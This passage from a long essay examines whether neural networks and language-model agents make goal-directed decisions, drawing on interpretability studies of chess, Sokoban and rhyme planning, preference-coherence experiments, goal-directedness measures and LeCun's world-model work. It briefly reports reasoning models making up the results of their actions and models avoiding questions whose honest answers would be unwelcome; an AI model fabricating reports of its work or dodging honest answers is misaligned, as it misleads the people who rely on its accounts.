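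On the other reading, the network could already have made a choice before it writes any reasoning text. By then it has passed the whole prompt, including the tool descriptions, through all its layers, and it could have compared the request with those descriptions on the way. People also make many choices before they can put their reasons into words. A strong chess player may see the right move at a glance and work out the justification afterwards, and few would deny that she chose it.

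The timing of the signal therefore doesn't show which of the two readings is correct. The signal reflects a goal-directed decision only if it depends on represented outcomes and a ranking of them. A researcher could test this by adding only that each call costs the user €50, while keeping the request and the tools the same. If the early signal weakened, and came back when the researcher erased the network's representation of the cost, the early commitment would be a decision in this sense. If adding the cost didn't change the signal, "reflex" would be the better word. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran this experiment. Their results show that an internal state makes a difference to the act, which is part of what List means by causal control, but they don't show whether that state represents any consequence.

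Another experiment, on five models, comes a little closer. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered models away from using tools. On maths problems, the average number of tool calls by Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights, fell from 1.55 to 0.13, and its accuracy fell from 76% to about 65%. On questions that required up-to-date information, its calls fell only from 1.73 to 1.48. If tool use were a bare reflex, the effect of steering should not depend on whether the model can do without the tool. But the comparison isn't clean, because Chen and colleagues used different steering directions for the code and search tools. They also found that different tools left largely different traces in the network, so there may be no single internal switch for "use a tool".

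### Looking ahead in chess

The rules of a board game fix what follows from each move, so researchers know exactly which consequences to look for. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. The researchers removed the search and kept only the network, which processes the board once and assigns a probability to each legal move.

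In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. If the network prefers the knight move because that move leads to checkmate, the vector for h4 should already affect its choice, although nothing moves there for another two turns.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with a method called activation patching:

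1. They changed one detail of the board so that the knight move was no longer best.
2. They ran the network on both boards and recorded its activity.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activity at one square with the activity from the altered board.
4. They measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

They repeated this on about 22,500 puzzles. Replacing the activity at the square of the later move, in one of the middle layers, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. (The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) Replacing the activity at the most influential of the other 61 squares, not counting the square of the first move and the square they had altered, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which takes 50% to about 37%.

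They also traced part of the route this information takes. One attention mechanism often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting that link to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

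In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves. The traces were weaker for later moves.

These results show that a network can do more than react to the position in front of it, but they don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network doesn't, and that have one clearly best line. Leela's training may also have helped it look ahead, because it learned from the output of an earlier version that did use a search program.

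### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

The Sokoban network's developers trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, without examples of search to imitate. It received a small penalty for each step and rewards for placing boxes on targets. Planning is useful in Sokoban because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible.

Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the boxes' paths from the network's activity with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle before pushing anything, and the plan in the network changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The detour incurs a few penalties for extra steps, but it gives the network more time to improve its plan before making a move it can't undo.

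Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later showed how the network builds the plan in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Parts of the network act as maps of the board. A high number on a square in the "right" map means a box on that square will later move right. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target, and learned weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route form. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 maps that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by about 58%, while clearing 37 other maps lowered it by about 11%.

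The weights that extend a path encode where a box ends up after a push. So they are part of a world model, although nobody built one into the network and its training method is called "model-free".

### Rhymes and computer code

Language models have no board, so researchers have looked for plans aimed at particular words. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" as already active before the second line began. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that tends to correspond to a recognisable word or idea. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit"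 features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would apply to other models and could also come out negative. They count a model as planning for a later word if two conditions hold:

- Some internal feature at an earlier position favours that word, meaning that it places the word among those it makes most probable.
- Suppressing the feature at that position changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the planned word never appears.

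If the feature affects the later word only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met both conditions. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last word, so Gemma apparently found the rhyme when it got there. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a model planned ahead.

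They also tested Gemma on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not clearly label the rest. In one task the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the number 1 near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was already active while the model was producing a comma several words earlier. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket at once and the program failed.

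This is a limited kind of planning, because the network prepares a word it will write later in a poem rather than an outcome in the world. To book a train in a goal-directed way, it would have to represent the arrival itself as well as the word "arrival".

### A theorem about world models

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof shows how an observer could recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

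Suppose an observer wants to know how likely an agent is to make a six-minute travel connection. The observer gives the agent the goal of trying the connection ten times and either succeeding at most *k* times or succeeding more than *k* times. The agent's first act commits it to one option, and a competent agent picks the more probable one. If the true chance is 0.7, it picks "more than *k*" when *k* is 6, since seven or more successes have a probability of 0.65. It picks "at most *k*" when *k* is 7, since eight or more have a probability of only 0.38. The observer can infer from this switch that the chance lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. A hundred attempts would give a much narrower range.

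The theorem generalises this to every transition in the environment, under strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. The agent must also come within a fixed fraction of the best possible chance of success on every goal up to a certain number of steps. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less. The result doesn't hold for an agent that is competent only at one-step goals.

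Language models don't meet these conditions. The booking agent sees only the part of the railway that appears in its record, timetables change, and nobody has shown that it comes close to the best possible result on every combination of goals. The theorem can still be a reason to expect that, as agents become reliable at longer and more varied tasks, their choices will contain more information about how the world works.

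But "contain" has a weak meaning here. A table listing the right act for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could recover the model from its entries. Yet looking up an act in the table involves no prediction of its consequences. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine how a network arrives at its choice.

### What a comparison of alternatives would look like

To compare alternatives, a network must represent the results of at least two acts, assign each act a value based on those results, and act on the difference. Predicting the results of only one act is not enough. Researchers can test for comparison by changing the predicted results. Making one act's result worse should move the choice towards the other act, while making both equally worse should leave the choice roughly unchanged.

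The Sokoban network does much of this. When two routes for a box are equally good, both appear in its maps at first. The marks for different directions on the same square suppress one another, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. In their 2024 study, they had found no sign that the network compares values, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search by evaluating several plans and picking the best.

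The researchers now think that the strength of the marks works as an unusual kind of learned value. Training penalised every step, but the marks on a long route are no weaker than those on a short one. The network tends to take short routes mainly because they are completed first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Choosing whichever route is completed first is a crude way to rank outcomes, but it is still a ranking, and it usually gives the right answer.

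The evidence for Leela is less direct. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz did, using 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. When he replaced the activity at the square of a later move in one line, Leela often became more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if the network weighs where each line leads. Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

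Researchers have found competing options inside language models, but they have not found a model that represents what two acts would lead to and chooses between them on that basis. Claude had two rhymes ready. In one programming task, an earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained to follow instructions, wrote a wrong formula while its activity pointed both to the "2" in the right formula and to a minus sign in the wrong one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the activity for the minus sign, the model wrote the right formula. Wu and colleagues found that a model is more likely to call the wrong tool when a request is about equally close to two tools. In each case the competing options were words, symbols or names of tools.

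A language-model agent can also represent and rank outcomes outside the network, in its written record. Before booking a train, it may list the 7 o'clock and 8 o'clock options with their fares and arrival times, and write that the first is better. The "Baby Shark" case is a reason not to assume that this text produces the booking, but an experimenter can test whether it does without access to the weights. They can change an arrival time or the verdict in the written comparison, let the model continue from there, and see which train it books.

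## Preferences and goals in behaviour

Researchers can also look for a ranking of outcomes without examining the network's internals, by offering a model many choices and checking whether its answers fit a single ranking. Goal-directed decisions depend on a ranking, so choices that fit none would be evidence that the model doesn't make such decisions. Choices that fit one are weaker evidence that it does, because a system can choose as if it had a ranking without representing one.

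### Fitting a ranking to choices

In a forced choice, the researcher describes two options and the model has to pick one. Researchers usually repeat each question and swap the order of the options, since some models tend to pick whichever comes first. They then look for utilities that reproduce the choices. A common formula makes the probability of picking option *i* over option *j* depend only on the difference between their utilities:

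P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*uⱼ* − *uᵢ*))

Suppose a model picks a direct train over a train with one change 73% of the time, and the train with one change over a coach 73% of the time. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce both figures. They also predict that the model will pick the direct train over the coach 88% of the time. Researchers test a fit on pairs like this one, which were not used to set the utilities. If the model picked the coach half the time, the utilities would describe only the first two pairs.

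Such predictions work only if choices are transitive, meaning that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the booking agent picks ticket A over ticket B. It also picks A+, which is ticket A with a free seat reservation, over plain A. But it picks B over A+. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would need *u*(A+) > *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(A+), which would make *u*(A+) greater than itself.

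A cycle can also cost money. If the agent holds B and will pay €1 for each swap it prefers, it pays to get A, then A+, then B again. It is then €3 poorer and holds the ticket it started with.

Any system that chooses partly at random will produce some cycles. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will, on average, produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. A model that always picks the option listed first produces a cycle whenever the researcher lists A before B, B before C, and C before A.

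### Coherence and size

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models forced choices among 510 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. According to the summary in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the choices were transitive and stable when repeated, a utility function fitted them, and larger and more capable models were more coherent.

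Ajayi and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's ranking extends to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took statements from the 2025 study and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, ranging, for example, from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They checked whether each set of seven formed a ladder from worst to best, and kept 100 ladders. They then compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should pick a higher rung over a given statement at least as often as a lower one. If it picks the fourth rung in 50% of trials and the fifth in 48%, the ladder fails for that statement. The table shows the share of ladder-statement pairs without any such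 drop.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Time to reason helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

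The models picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder about 97% of the time, so they recognised the order. They failed to apply it consistently when they compared the rungs with something else.

Still, the score exaggerates the incoherence in one respect. A fall from 0.98 to 0.95 counts as a failure, even though the model still picks the ladder's option nearly every time and its preferences therefore form no cycle. Chance can also cause dips. If a model's true probabilities for two neighbouring rungs were 0.5 and 0.6, 20 independent trials of each would put them in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

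The score can also be too high, because a model whose responses don't change across the rungs has a flat curve, which always passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also unusually flat curves. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the score but lowered the share of cases with a clear upward trend, so flatter curves may account for part of the improvement.

Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three were about personal freedom, and four were about life and species.

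The two studies' findings on coherence are compatible because they tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether choices among fixed options are consistent with one another, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the same ranking holds when the options change. Goal-directed decisions depend more on the second kind of consistency, since an agent at work rarely faces the exact options a researcher tested.

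### Working for a preferred outcome

Even a coherent ranking may not influence what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted 28 rankings, one for each model in each of four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Such rankings often include preferences that developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, so it matters whether models act on them.

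Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. One prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

Zhou and Ackerman used the same kind of comparison to test three other changes to the prompt. In the table, 50% means the change made no difference to the judges' verdicts.

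| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no clear difference for any model on any of the four tasks. The plea for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to notice.

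Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several other explanations. Using outcomes further apart in the ranking did not increase the effect, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the essays. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. The models were not already doing their best, because the high-ranked outcomes also produced no improvement over the prompt without a plea for effort.

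This is good evidence that the fitted utilities are not standing desires that a model brings to every task, but weaker evidence that outcomes never affect what a model does. In the questionnaire, the models chose between outcomes directly. In the competition, the outcomes were a side effect of a writing task, and the models may have treated them as irrelevant to writing a good translation. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

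The models did write worse when winning would fund a harmful cause. They may have represented the outcome of winning and ranked it low, or training may have linked any mention of harm to reluctant, weaker answers. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the sponsor fund the harmful cause only if the entry loses. A model trying to prevent the harm would then write better than usual, while a model reacting to the mention of harm would still write worse.

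### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the studies so far, the models chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten providers had to start the task they picked. They chose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of work from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks compiled by OpenAI. To save money, the researchers stopped the GDPval work after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this when they chose.

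Most models picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This held when output length was equal, so a preference for writing less does not fully explain it. The difference was larger in more capable models.

To assemble the questions, Wang and colleagues first let the models write about anything they liked. Most of the essays were contemplative, and the most common topics were memory and attention. The researchers then wrote questions that would draw out similar text and mixed them with questions from Quora. Nearly every model liked the researchers' questions best. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. That feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, so a model would pick it over an otherwise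 similar question only about 14% of the time.

More capable models also made fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position, which produces cycles by itself. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the GDPval tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair for judging how far to trust a model's choices, but the filtered results are more relevant to whether better models have more orderly values, and they leave that uncertain.

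Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent" because the developers had no apparent reason to train them. For example, the models show an aversion to tedious work, even though customers buy them to do it. The models learned from text in which people complain about tedium, but the researchers could not tell whether the aversion came from there because they did not test networks that had only been pretrained.

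The study defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which is a form of selection. Its results do not show that a model represents what an hour of sorting words would be like, or even how long the list of words is, and ranks that task below writing metaphors.

### How much of its ability a system uses

A different approach starts from a goal that the researcher has given the system and asks how fully the system pursues it. Success alone is a poor measure, since a clumsy but determined system may fail while a capable one succeeds with little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

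goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the system uses everything it has, and 0 means that it does no better than acting at random.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and picking two blocks at random gives 16 cm on average. The model is not given the heights but can measure the blocks with an imprecise tool as often as it likes. If it measured as carefully as it can, it would still make an occasional mistake, and its towers would average 17.8 cm. Its towers actually average 17.2 cm, so its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.67.

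Everitt and colleagues gave the model the parts of the task separately to find out what it could achieve. For the tower, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the towers would be if the model made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025 on this task and three others, such as dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so.

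The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap. The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain why the models measured less well.

A low score can have causes other than weak pursuit of the goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. People make similar trade-offs when they save energy on a task. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursues a goal given in its prompt, so the score does not cover any aims it acquired in training. The findings are also old for this field and leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their actions.

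A high score does not prove that a system makes goal-directed decisions either, since a program that looks up its moves in a stored list could also score 1. The score is better evidence when the system has to handle something new. In one task, a fifth of each model's actions went wrong at random, and the two best models still built towers about as well as their abilities allowed, which they would not have done by following a fixed list of moves.

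### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. By this measure, a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps predict what it does.

To get a prediction from a goal, they imagine choosers at every level of competence, from useless to perfect. At each level, the chooser's behaviour is as random as that amount of success allows, so the prediction assumes nothing about it beyond its goal and its competence. Since entropy is a measure of randomness, they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among *n* acts it is:

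MEG = max over *β* of the average of [ln *p*(*a* | *s*, *β*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *a* is the act, *s* is the situation, and *p*(*a* | *s*, *β*) is the probability that a chooser with competence *β* would do *a* in *s*. The formula uses the value of *β* that best predicts the system's behaviour and measures how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the position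 of the cheese predicts its moves just as well.

MEG treats competence differently from Everitt and colleagues' measure. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese only 80% of the time despite doing its best. It would score 1 on their measure but 0.19 on MEG, because its behaviour is only modest evidence that it is after the cheese. Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, even perfect behaviour scored lower on MEG, because a system could more easily have reached the target by accident.

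### Dependence on the observer's frame

Both measures require someone to choose what counts as the goal. Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency is relative to a frame of reference, would say that other judgements about agency also depend on the observer's choices. Whether a system is the source of its own acts depends on which causes the observer includes, and whether it adapts depends on which changes the observer counts. For example, a fixed rule that gives different answers to different questions looks adaptive if the observer counts changes in the answers rather than changes in the rule.

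Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, direct the objection at MEG and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The mouse's goal, they note, could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three predict the same path through the maze. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for some looks the same as one that is wandering. And if a second mouse wants the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

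One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 300 km/h relative to the track, and anyone can check both claims. Similarly, once an observer has specified the possible acts and the goal, how well the goal predicts the acts no longer depends on the observer.

This reply works only if some frames are better than others, because otherwise every system gets a high score in some frame. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to perform those acts. They therefore recommend measuring goals by the system's effects on the world, which gives a rock a score of 0 because it has no alternative acts.

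The broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees is harder to exclude, but changing the effects of its actions would expose it. If an engineer rewires the heating so that the 20-degree setting produces 25 degrees, a system aiming for 20 would change the setting once it detected the heat, whereas the broken thermostat would not. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to later work. The same method answers much of Rajcic and Søgaard's question about the cheese. Swapping the piece of cheese for a different one, or feeding the mouse first, would show which description of the mouse's goal best predicts its behaviour.

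The observer still has to decide what to measure. Suppose the booking agent has come to favour one railway company. A researcher who records only arrival times and fares might never notice, and would get a low score even though the agent pursues this goal quite reliably. A high score for a well-chosen goal is therefore more informative than a low score, which may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong thing.

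### What kind of decision this supports

All of these studies show selection, and they give some support to goal-directed decisions, though mostly within a single task. A model's choices among described outcomes usually follow an order that predicts its choices between new pairs, and models with a goal in their prompt take many of the actions that would achieve it. The order is less reliable when the outcomes change, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did not act on it when writing. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network compared any outcomes.

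The evidence for autonomous decisions is weaker still. The fact that no developer intended a model's aversion to tedium does not show that the aversion is the model's own goal. A car can pull to the left without anyone intending it, and nobody would call that the car's own goal.

It would be unfair to demand perfect coherence before saying that a system decides, because people also depart from expected utility and often choose differently from how they say they would. If people make decisions despite these inconsistencies, a similar amount of inconsistency can't show that a model makes none. Ajayi and colleagues compared their models with an ideal score of nearly 100%, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of a human comparison among their limitations. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the models in these experiments are more or less consistent than people would be.

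Human inconsistency is a less suitable standard for deciding how far to rely on a model. Ajayi and colleagues care about coherence because trusting someone requires some idea of how they will act in a new case. A traveller can get to know a human assistant's quirks, which affect only the people that assistant works for. But thousands of booking agents may run on the same model and share its quirks. If the model tends to pick whichever ticket is listed first, a seller who finds out can put an overpriced ticket at the top of the list and sell it to many of them.

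## What deep-learning researchers say

People who argue that AI can't make genuine decisions often appeal to the people who understand neural networks best. Five of the field's best-known researchers have spoken at length about planning, goals or agency since the start of 2025. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on neural networks. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, won the award for 2024. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran the AI team at Tesla.

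None of them has answered the three steps of the argument one by one, so the table is an interpretation of what they have said.

| Researcher | Present AI only recognises patterns | So it cannot decide | So no serious danger soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Largely agrees about language models | Agrees about most current agents, not about neural networks in general | Calls such agents possibly dangerous, but expects human-level AI to take a long time |
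| Sutton | Largely agrees about language models | Agrees about language models outside mathematics, not about learned systems in general | Expects AI to take over eventually, without giving a date |
| Hinton | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Bengio | Disagrees about agents | Disagrees about agents | Disagrees |
| Karpathy | Thinks present agents lack several abilities | Has no quarrel with the word | Expects dependable agents to take about a decade |

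LeCun and Sutton are natural sources for a sceptic to cite, since both think language models are a dead end. But neither holds that a learned system can never make decisions, and both want to build systems that do.

### LeCun on acting without foresight

LeCun's main complaint about the agents companies are building is that almost none of them can predict the outcomes of their actions. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience this in April 2026, calling it "a very bad way to produce an action" and adding that it might be dangerous. In the terms used earlier, he thinks these agents select without making goal-directed decisions. A sceptic can quote him in support of the second step, but not for the conclusion that the agents are therefore safe, because he thinks agents that lack foresight still act, but do so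 less well.

LeCun wants to give machines a world model to plan with. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* as saying that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He regards reasoning as a search through a world model. Someone planning a trip to Paris starts with the large steps and fills in smaller ones, without planning individual muscle movements. He describes the written reasoning of language models as a very inefficient way of getting them to do something similar.

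Some evidence supports his view. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. A system with a proper map of the city could have found another route. The same article cites Melanie Mitchell's warning that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model should contain.

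But "completely incapable" is too strong. LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he says most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols. Yet a programmer has to anticipate what a program will do when it runs, so a model that codes well must have some way of getting consequences right. The Sokoban network is another reason for caution, because it learned to plan without being given a world model or a search program. It was not a language model, but it shows that training can produce an ability that nobody designed in. The exception for code matters in practice because agents that work on computers act mainly through code and commands.

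LeCun has two arguments that training on text can't be extended far enough. One compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child receives through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, so by that age the two eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes. The text used to pretrain a large language model contains about as much data, and he says a person would need 400,000 years to read it.

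The calculation shows that children learn from something other than reading, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of what they learn. A child staring at a wall receives as many bytes as one watching her father cook. Children born blind receive only a fraction of the data, yet they also learn to reason and plan. They move about, touch things and find out what happens, which suggests that acting on the world matters more than the volume of visual data.

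LeCun's other argument is that the errors of models that generate one token at a time grow exponentially with the length of the output. It appears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The formula, from one of his lectures, gives the probability that *n* tokens are all correct as (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*, where *e* is the chance of an error at each token. This probability falls to about a half after 69 tokens if *e* is 1%, and after 693 tokens if *e* is 0.1%. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on length, since a model that makes a tenth of the errors can produce about ten times as many tokens with the same reliability. It also leaves out the repairs that real agents sometimes make.

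### What LeCun would build

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that LeCun helped to develop at Meta and that makes his position on neural networks clear. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture. The researchers hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict an abstract representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. LeCun explains why with the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. We can predict that the pen will fall if she lets go, but not in which direction. A network predicting every pixel must guess the direction too, while an abstract representation can leave it out.

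The researchers then used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of the arm's position, to train a second network. It predicts how a movement of the arm will change the representation. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system plans as follows:

1. A program draws many random sequences of arm movements.
2. The network predicts the representation that each sequence would lead to.
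3. The program measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal picture, and keeps the closest ones.
4. It draws new sequences similar to those and repeats the comparison several times.
5. The robot makes only the first movement of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the goal picture's representation is (5, 2). The network predicts (1, 2) if the arm moves left and (4, 3) if it moves right. The distance to the goal is the sum of the absolute differences, which is 4 for left and 2 for right, so the arm moves right. If a person supplies a different goal picture, with representation (0, 2), the distances are 1 for left and 5 for right, and the arm moves left. A change in the network's predictions could also reverse the choice.

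This is a goal-directed decision in the sense defined earlier, and a clearer case than anything researchers have found inside a language model. It is also computed by matrix arithmetic, because the network that predicts the results of movements is a transformer with about 300 million weights, the same general type as a language model. So LeCun can't think that such arithmetic rules out deciding, and his work is a counterexample to the claim that it does.

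The system is still limited. In three tests of reaching for a point, the arm came within 4 cm of its target, in laboratories absent from its training data. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that the system completed 65 to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. For these longer tasks, the researchers also had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the object. H-JEPA, a later study that LeCun co-wrote, aims to remove that need. In it, a higher-level network plans further ahead, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below.

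Errors can accumulate in the robot's network as well as in language models, because the network also feeds its own predictions back in to predict further ahead. Assran and colleagues added a training step to reduce this, and the robot plans again after every movement. A language-model agent that checks each result before its next command gets some of the same protection.

Another preprint that LeCun co-wrote is about assessing choices once their outcomes are known. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the problem with a boat that an unknown current pushes off course, and asks where it would have ended up on another heading in the same current. According to the preprint, a model trained only on what actually happened can't determine this by itself, however much data it has. The proposed method uses the observed result to correct the model's prediction for the other heading. In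 four physical simulators, the corrected predictions accounted for 86–96% of the variation in outcomes, up from 38–46%. The researchers say that such reasoning can separate a bad decision from bad luck, so they presumably think that this kind of system can make decisions.

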